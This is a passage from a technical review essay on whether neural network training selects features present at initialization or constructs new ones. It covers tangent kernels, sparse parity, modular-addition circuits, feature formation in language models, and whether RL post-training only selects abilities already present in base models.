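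The kernel changed very quickly in the first two or three epochs, or passes through the training data, then kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant. It slowed at about the point where the network becomes stable to the order of the data, in the sense Frankle and colleagues had defined for lottery tickets.

To see whether the new kernels were better, Fort and colleagues trained the full network for a while, linearized it at that point, and then trained only the linear approximation. When they switched after three or four epochs, the error was at most a third of what it was when they linearized the network at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs, the linearized network roughly matched ordinary training. They stopped each linearized run at its lowest test error, which makes the linear method look slightly better than it is.

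These results are consistent with a weaker version of Wentworth's proposal. By between 15% and 45% of the way through training, the tangent space contains a function about as good as the finished network, and the rest of training could in principle just select it. But the network had to learn from the data before it had such a tangent space. The original proposal fails even when training takes very small steps. During the first few epochs, ordinary training at a very low learning rate still beat linearized training from the same point. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) also divides training into a strongly non-linear phase and a later, roughly linear one, which it calls lazy.

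*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that in networks that generalize long after they fit their training data, the internal representations were already changing before generalization began. This counts against some researchers' idea that there might be a lazy phase at the beginning too, at least in such networks.

There is much less evidence for transformers. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the tangent kernel of a vision transformer through 800 epochs of training. The kernel's distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and stayed near zero afterwards, and the kernel looked the same in every check from epoch 219 onwards. The kernel does stabilize quickly, as the paper concludes, but only after a large early change. Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern, but the transformer result comes from only ten data points, and the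 paper does not test how well the transformer would have done if linearized at the start.

No complete theory fills the gap. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives formulas for how a transformer's error falls as resources increase, but its guarantees cover a feature-learning method only if the weights end up close to their starting values. It also cites work suggesting that transformers with realistic settings can leave the lazy regime. None of these works measures how far the kernel of a large language model moves, so conclusions about those models rely on less direct evidence, such as Heap and colleagues' comparison of features in trained and random models.

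### A task that no fixed kernel learns cheaply

Accuracy gaps on image datasets depend on the details of the networks, but for some tasks every fixed kernel provably needs far more examples than SGD. In one such task, the network receives d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is −1 if two particular inputs are equal and +1 if they differ, and the network isn't told which two.

The argument against kernels, from *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025), is short. There are N = d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs of inputs, and therefore N possible target functions. These functions are uncorrelated with one another, so we can think of them as N perpendicular directions. A kernel method with n training examples can only produce weighted sums of n functions, and which functions these are doesn't depend on the labels. Such sums fill at most n dimensions, so on average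 they can capture at most a share n/N of a target. To guarantee an error of at most ε on every target, the method needs

n ≥ (1 − ε) × N

For 1,000 inputs and an error of 10%, that is about 450,000 examples. The bound holds for any kernel we choose before seeing the labels, including the tangent kernel of any random network.

In *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Glasgow (2023) proved that ordinary SGD on a network with one hidden layer of rectifiers can learn this task from about d examples times some power of log d. The proof doesn't specify the power, so it doesn't give an exact number for 1,000 inputs. But when the number of inputs doubles, a kernel needs about four times as many examples, while SGD needs only a little more than twice as many. The network starts with small weights. At first its neurons develop almost independently, and some grow rapidly in the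 directions of the two relevant inputs.

The advantage can be larger on harder tasks. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) describes a large family of polynomials of degree p in d inputs that gradient descent can learn from about d² examples, while the tangent kernel needs about d^p. For 100 inputs and degree 4, that is 10,000 examples versus 100 million, ignoring constants. The proof doesn't cover training the hidden and output layers together, which is the usual practice. In an experiment, *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to decide whether two symbols are the same. Networks in the rich regime learned the general concept, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations that took much more training data to learn.

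In the two theoretical cases, the answer depends on only a few of the input's many features. Learning which features matter helps more on such tasks than on most others, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about photographs or text. But the gaps rule out the general claim that training a network amounts to choosing from the tangent space of its initial weights, because SGD learns these functions from fewer examples than any method limited to that fixed space would need.

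### More movement doesn't mean better features

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that a network that changes more doesn't necessarily generalize better, as we might expect it to if feature learning explains why networks generalize. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the internal representations change, from the quality of the features. They measure quality as the error of the network's tangent kernel minus the error of the trained network.

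To test whether strength predicts quality, they trained networks on both correct and shuffled labels. Shuffled labels contain nothing that could help on new data, so a good measure of useful features should differ between the two cases. For an image network on CIFAR-10, neither the change in the tangent kernel nor measures based on the last hidden layer distinguished them.

On staircase functions, artificial targets in which each term builds on earlier ones, the kernel changed more for correct labels than for shuffled ones when there were more than about 3,000 examples. The difference disappeared when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, even though this hardly affected the network's error on new data. If the larger output had made the network fully lazy, its error should have risen to the kernel's, which is orders of magnitude higher on this task. Small changes to the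 kernel can probably be decisive if they are in the right directions, and a measure of total change would miss them.

The same paper has some of the best evidence for fixed kernels. On CIFAR-10, the error of a wide ResNet and that of its tangent kernel fell at about the same rate up to roughly 10,000 training images. Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap, but they used the full dataset, and their linearized networks never fitted it. So for a moderately sized set of ordinary images, a fixed set of features may be nearly as good as a learned one, and an experiment of that size could easily miss the importance of feature learning.

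Göring and colleagues still think features can matter. On staircase functions and similar targets, their networks beat the kernel by orders of magnitude once trained on more than about 1,000 examples, which they attribute to high-quality features that did not exist at initialization. They criticize theories that use the amount of change to explain generalization. A large move from the initial weights shows that training built something, but what it built may not be useful.

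### Random sampling can produce learned features

The Gaussian process that Mingard and colleagues used excludes feature learning because its kernel does not depend on the training labels, as Helias, Lindner and colleagues explain in *Lecture notes* (2026). The forum poster who criticized the tangent-space view was sceptical of Mingard and colleagues' result for this reason, and expected the match between SGD and random sampling to fail on harder tasks.

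However, the features are missing because the width is infinite, not because of Bayesian sampling. Helias and colleagues show that features appear in the posterior when the number of examples grows in proportion to the width. Mingard and colleagues' main experiment had about ten training images for each neuron in a hidden layer, so the network wasn't obviously in the lazy regime. The Gaussian process may have predicted the network's behavior well because fixed features are enough to tell even digits from odd ones.

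To see how sampling can produce features, imagine drawing finite networks at random and throwing away all those that fail on the training data. If a network can only succeed when some of its neurons respond to the relevant inputs, then the networks that survive will have such neurons. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, turn this idea into an estimate of how much data a network needs:

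number of examples ≥ c × log(1 / p)

Here p is the probability that a random network closely matches the target, and c depends mainly on how strictly the posterior penalizes errors. Each example can raise the odds of a good network only by a limited factor, so the rarer good networks are, the more examples it takes to find one. If c is 1 and one random network in e^500 matches the target, learning the target takes at least 500 examples. Rubin and colleagues also find that these rare random networks, though untrained, have an internal structure that resembles the result of feature learning.

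Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, studied the change from random to learned features in more detail. Mingard also co-wrote this paper. They used Langevin training, which is gradient descent on the full training set plus a constant pull of every weight towards zero and random noise at each step. With small steps and enough time, this procedure samples networks from a Bayesian posterior. The pull towards zero acts as the prior, and the amount of noise sets how much error the posterior allows.

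The network had 512 hidden neurons and 35 inputs, each +1 or −1, and its target was the product of four of those inputs. With 100 examples, the network's output had essentially no correlation with the target. The correlation jumped suddenly at some critical number of examples below 1,000. Only 9 of the 512 neurons became strongly aligned with the target, and their weights on the four relevant inputs grew much larger than those on the other 31. In the infinite-width Gaussian process, by contrast, the correlation rose smoothly and no neuron specialized.

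The researchers attribute the jump to a feedback loop they call self-reinforcing input feature selection. All the neurons respond to the same remaining error, but a neuron that is already slightly aligned with the target receives a larger update and becomes more aligned. This shrinks the remaining error, so the other neurons get a weaker signal, and the pull towards zero outweighs it.

They tested the explanation by comparing two simplified theories of the posterior. In the first, each neuron responds only to the average behaviour of the others. This theory predicted roughly when the jump would happen, but greatly underestimated how much the network improved afterwards. The second theory adds an adjustable penalty for each input, which falls for useful inputs and rises for the rest. With this addition, it closely matched the measured errors across different amounts of data and noise. The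 maximum noise at which learning can begin shrinks as irrelevant inputs are added in the first theory, but depends only on the number of relevant inputs in the second.

These results cover networks with one hidden layer and targets that depend on few inputs, and Göring and colleagues say that deeper networks may need a different account. Langevin training also differs from the SGD that people use in practice. But the Bayesian description is exact for Langevin training once it has run long enough to settle, and the networks clearly learn features. By then the probability of ending with a given network no longer depends on the initial weights, so the features of the nine specialized neurons can't have come from those weights.

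## How does a new feature come into existence during training?

Langevin training eventually erases all trace of the initial weights, but ordinary training stops long before then, so the weights a neuron starts with can still affect what it becomes. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, followed single neurons through gradient descent to find out how.

### A race between neurons

Pinson analysed networks that sort inputs into two classes using one hidden layer of rectifiers. We can picture a neuron's incoming weights as an arrow in the space of possible inputs. The arrow's direction determines what the neuron responds to, and its length determines how strongly. Because of the rectifier, a neuron learns only from the examples that activate it.

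Suppose all the weights start out small. The untrained network then gives each class a probability of about one half on every example, so all the errors are about the same size. Each neuron's outgoing weights turn to favour whichever class activates it more, and its arrow turns towards a target:

target direction = (sum of active inputs from the favoured class) − (sum of active inputs from the other class)

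For example, suppose a neuron's arrow starts at (1, 0), and the inputs (3, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) activate it. If the first two inputs belong to one class and the third to the other, the target is (3, 2), and the arrow turns 34° anticlockwise. As with neuron A in the three-neuron network, different labels could turn it clockwise.

The gradient mostly turns an arrow that is far from its target and mostly lengthens one that is close. Once a neuron is fairly close, its arrow grows exponentially:

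length ∝ e^(λ‖γ‖ cos(δ) t)

Here t is training time, λ is the learning rate, ‖γ‖ is the strength of the error signal that reaches the neuron, and δ is the angle between the arrow and its target.

Suppose λ‖γ‖ is 1, and two neurons have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, or angles of 26° and 53°. By t = 10, the first neuron's arrow has grown by a factor of e⁹ and the second's by e⁶. If they started equally long, the first is now e³, or about 20, times as long as the second. The outgoing weights grow at the same rate, so the first neuron's effect on the output is about 400 times as large. (Pinson's formula for the product of the incoming and outgoing lengths omits the resulting factor of 2 in the exponent, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) The example exaggerates the gap because it holds both angles fixed, whereas the slower neuron would keep turning.

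As the leading neurons grow, the network starts to get the examples they respond to right, and the error signal shrinks for every other neuron that responds to those examples. If ‖γ‖ falls to a tenth of its original value, the arrow with a cosine of 0.6 takes 12 units of time to double in length instead of 1.2, so the slower neurons rarely catch up. Pinson proposes this race as the mechanism behind the lottery ticket conjecture.

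Neurons that respond to different examples take part in different races, which run at different speeds. On artificial data with four clusters at different distances from the origin, the loss fell in four separate steps. Pruning such a network early risks removing neurons that were about to win a slow race. The targets can also move once the loss begins to fall, which gives some of the slower neurons another chance to win. For both reasons, Pinson thinks nobody can fully predict the winners from the network's early state.

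To test the theory, Pinson trained networks of 250 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. With 200 images and very small initial weights, the results matched the theory well. A neuron's angle to its target at initialization largely predicted how large its weights became, and its angle at step 500, just before the loss fell, predicted this very well. Many neurons ended up nearly parallel. Merging them left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%.

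The effect weakened when the initial weights had a more conventional size. The neurons aligned less, merging them now changed the loss, and the exponential growth was less distinct. The growth was even less distinct with 2,000 images instead of 200. Early angles still predicted the final sizes in both cases, but Pinson shows this in plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how well. Both changes bring the experiment closer to normal practice, so a good start probably matters less in realistic networks than the theory suggests.

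### Features that training completes or rejects

In Bebchuk and Shavit's toy networks, researchers can watch whether individual features form. The networks learn formulas that are true when all four inputs in at least one group, called a clause, are true. In a finished feature, one neuron's responses to a clause's four inputs have a set pattern of signs. All four are positive if the neuron raises the network's output, while one is positive and three are negative if the neuron lowers it. Such a pattern could form for any pair of neuron and clause.

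Bebchuk and Shavit found that training completed some of the patterns that started with at most one wrong sign but rejected others. It rejected them more often on neurons that had many other nearly finished patterns, probably because features that share a neuron interfere with one another. Training also completed some patterns that had not looked promising early on.

They illustrate the process with a single run, using a mask that keeps the largest 25% of the trained network's first-layer weights:

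| State of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network after training | 0.978 |
| Trained weights under the mask | 0.725 |
| Initial weights under the mask | 0.856 |
| Masked network after retraining from the initial weights | 0.963 |

The initial weights worked better under this mask than the trained weights did, even though the mask came from the trained weights. One reason is that each response depends on many weights, so deleting three quarters of the initial weights changed the signs and produced many finished patterns that the intact network did not have. Some of the 0.856 therefore comes from the mask, as with strong tickets.

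A good mask seems to put promising patterns where training can use them, rather than simply producing more of them everywhere. In another experiment, Bebchuk and Shavit compared masks derived from training with random masks of the same size. With both kinds, about 37% of all places started with at most one wrong sign. Among the places that went on to hold a finished feature, 69% had started that way with the derived masks and 55% with the random ones.

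Retraining often rebuilds the same features on different neurons. In the illustrated run, one neuron would have ended up with four features if all its early patterns had survived, but training moved one of them to another neuron. The family of codes, meaning the set of sign patterns for each clause, persists from one training run to the next, but the neurons that carry them can change. If a ticket were a small finished circuit inside the initial network, we would expect its parts to stay on the same neurons.

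### More neurons, more chances

Frankle and Carbin's point that a larger network has more chances of a good start also applies to single neurons. If a feature needs four particular signs, and each sign is random at the start, a given neuron has all four right with probability 1/16. The chance that at least one neuron does is 64% among 16 neurons and 87% among 32.

Adding neurons helps less when a feature needs a precise direction among many inputs. With 1,024 inputs, as in Pinson's experiment, the best of 250 random weight vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a fixed target direction, and the best of a million would reach only about 0.15. Even a very wide network is therefore unlikely to start with a neuron close to the right direction, so gradient descent has to rotate the weights most of the way.

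Bebchuk and Shavit tested the effect of width while keeping the number of first-layer weights at 256. A network with 16 hidden neurons scored 0.707, while one with 32 neurons and half of its first-layer weights removed at random scored 0.736. The number of finished features rose from 46 to 98, roughly in proportion to the number of places where one could form. We would expect this if every place had about the same chance of forming a feature. But a wider network can also spread its features over more neurons, so they interfere less, and the experiment doesn't separate this benefit from that of having more chances to form one.

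Choosing the mask well helped too. With a mask derived from a trained 32-neuron network, accuracy rose to 0.767, close to the 0.771 of the full 32-neuron network, which has twice as many weights. In much wider networks of 128 or 256 neurons, all the methods of choosing a mask did about equally well.

### A circuit for addition

A feature on one neuron is only part of an algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the entire algorithm that a small transformer had learned for addition modulo 113, then traced how it developed during training. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers and soon fitted them, but it didn't generalize to the other pairs until around epoch 10,000. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

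The trained network adds two numbers a and b as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πk/113 times the number. The whole number k is called the frequency.
2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two angles to get the sine and cosine of their sum.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less for the others.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add up the scores.

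The last step is necessary because any single frequency leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Summing all five frequencies with equal weights gives that wrong answer only about 1.4 and the right answer 5.

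Removing any of these five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing everything else made it slightly better. Having identified the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on it at earlier points in training:

- **Epochs 0 to 1,400:** The network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies.
- **Epochs 1,400 to 9,400:** The circuit formed gradually, while the loss on new pairs stayed high.
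- **Epochs 9,400 to 14,000:** The network lost its memorized solution, and its performance on new pairs improved suddenly.

Weight decay, the same pull towards zero that Langevin training uses, drove the last phase and probably the second too. Without it or a similar constraint, the networks never generalized. Most of the circuit was already in place before the sudden improvement around epoch 10,000.

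The frequencies a network uses vary with the random seed. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the initial weights determine which frequencies are used in a simpler network with one hidden layer, trained on addition modulo 23. Any list of 23 numbers can be written as a constant plus 11 waves of different frequencies, so a neuron's random weights contain all 11 frequencies from the start.

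Each frequency appears as one wave in the neuron's incoming weights and another in its outgoing weights. For the pair to help with addition, the outgoing wave's phase, or horizontal shift, has to be twice the incoming wave's. When the initial weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another. Training moves each pair toward this alignment, and a pair grows faster the closer it is to being aligned. The frequency whose waves start out largest and best aligned outgrows the others until it is almost the only one left in the neuron. He, Wang and colleagues proved this for neurons that square their input. In experiments with 512 rectifier neurons, each neuron also ended with a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

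This is some of the clearest evidence for selection. All the frequencies are present in the intact network, gradient descent acts on each of them from the first step, and the initial weights determine which one each neuron keeps. But random weights contain the waves only in a weak sense, because the same 23 numbers could equally be written as a sum of many other sets of patterns. Nothing in the initial weights singles out the waves, which grow because they suit addition.

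No single neuron can do the addition alone. Each one produces the right signal mixed with errors that depend on its phase. These errors largely cancel when many neurons with evenly spread phases contribute to the output, though smaller peaks remain at some wrong answers. The algorithm therefore depends on coordination between neurons, which was absent from the initial weights.

### Hidden progress on parity

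The task of comparing two unknown inputs, on which SGD beats every fixed kernel, is a simple case of sparse parity. In sparse parity, the network has to tell whether the number of ones among k of its n input bits is odd or even, without being told which k. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help predict the answer, so the network seems unable to approach the solution gradually.

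*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that many kinds of network learn this task abruptly. One natural explanation is that SGD searches at random until it finds the right bits. A random search would take about as many steps as the networks needed, so the training time can't rule it out.

Barak and colleagues rejected that explanation after analysing the gradient. On average, the gradient for weights on the relevant bits differs slightly from the gradient for the other weights, so SGD steadily amplifies the relevant weights long before the loss or accuracy improves. As with modular addition, the network can build a feature gradually even when its performance jumps suddenly.

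### Features in language models

Researchers can compare snapshots of a language model saved during training, even though they can't list its features in advance. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 snapshots from 143,000 steps of training. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on all the snapshots together. The crosscoder represents each feature by a single pattern of activity but gives it a separate direction in each snapshot, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present.

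In the middle layers, some features already existed in the random network, and these mostly faded during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through. In the first two layers, by contrast, most features existed from the start, which fits with Heap and colleagues' finding that random language models have many features that respond to single tokens.

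The loss had already fallen a long way by step 1,000. Ge and colleagues found that until then the model was mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. It can apparently learn these statistics without many new features.

The directions of the later features also changed sharply around step 1,000. For most of them, the directions before and after were almost perpendicular, which is typical of two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions. After that, they turned slowly and stayed similar through the end of training. This is weak evidence against the idea that training amplified a faint early version of each feature. If it had, we would expect the earlier direction to resemble the later one, but the crosscoder's estimate of a direction may be mostly noise when the feature is barely present.

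Simpler features tended to appear first. Features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Earlier research had found that induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token, so this order suggests that training builds later features out of earlier ones, as evolution does. But the overall trend is modest, with a correlation of 0.31 across 100 features between a feature's complexity, as rated by a language model, and when it was strongest.

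Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that three language models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. A Pythia model with a billion weights went from near-chance accuracy on this task to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, or about 500 steps, many of the important features detected specific pieces of words, such as "-ans". After 4 billion, or about 2,000 steps, the model had features for broader categories, such as plural nouns that refer to people.

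Bayazit and colleagues found that the most important features at 4 billion tokens were largely still in use at the end of training, but that new ones kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off. A model can therefore keep changing how it does a task after its test performance stops improving. The new features included detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features specific to one language gave way to features shared across several.

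In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also found thresholds at which features for particular concepts appear, both during training and as models get larger.

A model's answers can be misleading about when a feature formed. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to a Pythia model trained for 1,000 steps, and it assigned a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When they passed the same internal activity through the readout of the fully trained model, "are" had the higher probability. The early model already represented the subject as plural, but its own readout could not yet use this information.

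The readout changes most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, around when Ge and colleagues' features begin to form. In small models trained from scratch, He, Shen and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the readout alone made the information show up sooner in the model's answers, with little effect on the final loss. Ge and colleagues measured internal activity directly, so this delay doesn't affect their dates for when features form. But researchers who look only at a model's answers could mistake a change in the readout for a new feature.

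### What does the starting position decide?

The four tests for telling selection from construction give different answers in these cases.

| Candidate | Works before training? | Can SGD detect it in the intact network? | Does initialization predict the winner? | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in Pinson's classifier | No, its weights are small and point the wrong way | Yes, the slopes turn and lengthen it | Largely, if the initial weights are small | Yes, in direction and length |
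| Sign pattern for a clause | Usually not; the average winner starts with 1.3 of its 4 signs wrong | Often, but crowded neurons reject some good candidates | In part; about six in ten winners start with at most one wrong sign | Yes, training corrects its signs |
| Wave in a neuron that learns addition | No, it is weak and out of phase | Yes, every frequency grows from the start | Yes, for each neuron's frequency | Its size and phase change, but its frequency doesn't |
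| Weights on the relevant bits in parity | No | Yes, through a small difference in slopes | Not which bits matter, since the data determine that | Yes, they grow |
| Later feature in a language model's middle layers | No sign of it | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, its direction turns |

In the small networks, the initial weights mainly influence which of several similar candidates develops. In Pinson's classifier, they help determine which neuron grows, but its target depends on how the training images are divided into classes. In modular addition, networks can learn to add using different frequencies, so the choice among them hardly affects the result. The data and the gradient account for what these solutions have in common. Similarly, retraining Bebchuk and Shavit's networks can move a feature to another neuron without changing what the feature detects.

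The initial weights could matter more when the available solutions behave differently on new inputs. Pinson's theory allows for this, because a neuron's starting direction determines which examples activate it, and therefore which target it turns towards. As a result, two neurons in the same network can learn different features from the same data.

The language model results don't settle the third test because Ge and colleagues followed only one training run of each model. To find out whether the initial weights influence which features a model develops, researchers would have to train several copies from different random weights on the same data in the same order, then compare the features that form.

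## Does post-training select among abilities a language model already has?

Pretraining produces a base language model by training a randomly initialized network to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rewards the good ones, and gradient descent makes similar answers more likely.

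Post-training starts from a network that already contains features built during pretraining. A base model may already be able to solve an equation or write dialogue for a villain. These abilities work in the intact network before post-training begins, whereas revealing a lottery ticket in a random network requires deleting weights. Researchers disagree about whether post-training does anything more than select among these abilities.

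### Why RL tends to select

In a common RL method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one answer in a group of eight is right, the right answer's advantage is 2.6 and each wrong answer's is −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026).

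So RL of this kind can reinforce a successful answer only after the model has produced one. But each update also changes the model that writes the next group of answers, so the model may later succeed in ways it couldn't at the start. Over a long run, repeated selection could therefore build new abilities, as it does in evolution.

### How few weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after RL. Depending on the model, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. The figure was 86% even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had about 8,000 steps of RL. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

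They then repeated the training from the same starting point in two cases, allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The new models did at least as well as the first ones on every test, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after the first run. Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

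Mukherjee and colleagues compare this subnetwork to a winning ticket, though the other weights stay in use. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. For example, fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged. This would fit the selection account, since a model should need little change to repeat something it already does.

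However, much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights have a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stay the same. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed. Training software often keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined such a copy for a model with 30 billion weights and found that only 0.54% of the copy's weights stayed the same through an update.

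RL still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning when the changes are measured more carefully. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) corrected for the number format and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after typical fine-tuning. But RL also uses lower learning rates, so rounding hides more of its changes. Rounding may also explain some of the overlap between the weights changed in different runs, because small weights need only small changes to register in any run.

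Sparse weight changes would be weak evidence for selection even without the rounding. In one model with 8 billion weights, 18.6% of them changed, or about 1.5 billion, which is more than enough to build something new. The weights that change also need not be special, since RL still worked when Adewuyi and colleagues trained only random subsets of the weights.

### Giving the base model more attempts

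A more direct test is to let the base model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, it should raise pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, and leave pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, about the same.

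Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using models with up to 32 billion weights. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. During one RL run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

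The base models' success doesn't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the answers to 25 school mathematics problems that a base model got right less than 5% of the time. They found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. They also tested distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Unlike RL, distillation raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k.

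*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that the base model's default answer got wrong and the RL model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

RL can apparently suppress a solution without destroying the ability to carry it out. In the arithmetic tasks of *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), RL made models less likely to start alternative solutions, but the models could still finish those solutions when researchers supplied the first operation.

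The point at which the base model overtakes the RL model is less reliable. Base models tend to write longer or less focused answers, so a length limit cuts off more of them. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that tight limits can create a crossing that wouldn't otherwise occur or hide a real one.

### Specialists near the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, searched among a model's possible weights instead of its possible answers. They made 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models and added a little random noise to every weight. With the 0.5-billion-weight model, no copy matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 8% did on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. With the 32-billion-weight model, 64% of the copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K and 60% did on Countdown. The improved copies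 were mostly specialists, since noise that helped with one task often hurt performance on others.

They turned this into a training method, RandOpt, which uses no gradients:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the pretrained model.
2. Test each copy on 200 training problems and keep the best 50.
3. Have those 50 answer each new question, and take the most common answer.

On models with up to 8 billion weights, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard RL methods that used the same amount of training computation. RandOpt had an advantage in this comparison because it used voting, while the RL models usually gave only one answer per question. Voting improves the RL models too.

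RandOpt may be the clearest case of selection in this debate. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits of information, far less than a strong ticket's mask contains, and the noise in each copy is unrelated to the task. Nearly everything that makes the 50 copies good at the task must therefore come from pretraining. Random guessing achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining, as we would expect from Scherlis and Belrose's estimates.

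The abilities RandOpt selects can be fairly superficial, though. A model with 3 billion weights reached 86.7% on GSM8K, but 19.0 of those points came from problems where the original model had found the right number and written it in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had actually got wrong. The gains also level off in larger models and with more guesses. Gan and Isola leave open whether learning dramatically new skills would require moving further from the pretrained weights.

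### Problems the base model never solved

Some recent RL runs seem to give models abilities that the starting model lacked. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some of them, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a model with a trillion weights, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. This suggests that RL first extends what the model can do and then makes it more reliable.

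The gain was larger in *AuXSpec* (2026), which used RL to train a model with 27 billion weights to write formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts per problem, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The RL model solved 88.2% of the problems within 8 attempts, more than the 85.7% its starting model solved within 256.

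*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) is more sceptical that RL creates new abilities. It re-examined problems that only the RL models had solved and found that the base models could often solve them too when given more samples or allowed longer responses. On competition mathematics and a set of harder physics problems, RL increased the share of solvable problems by at most about two percentage points. The type of task may explain part of the disagreement, since pretraining data probably contain far more worked mathematics than formal specifications.

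An invented puzzle language gives better control over what the model has already seen. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned a 2010 robot-sorting game into a programming language with new syntax. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of the test problems in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. RL that rewarded only fully correct programs did not improve the model, because every answer failed.

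They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps of this, the model occasionally wrote a complete solution. They switched back to rewarding only full solutions, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%.

Partial credit let RL reinforce intermediate programs that didn't solve the problem, and later programs developed from them. This process was more like evolution than a choice from a fixed set of programs. The base model could probably already handle general ideas such as branching and pattern matching, so the model may have built the full strategy from parts it learned in pretraining.

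### New combinations of known skills

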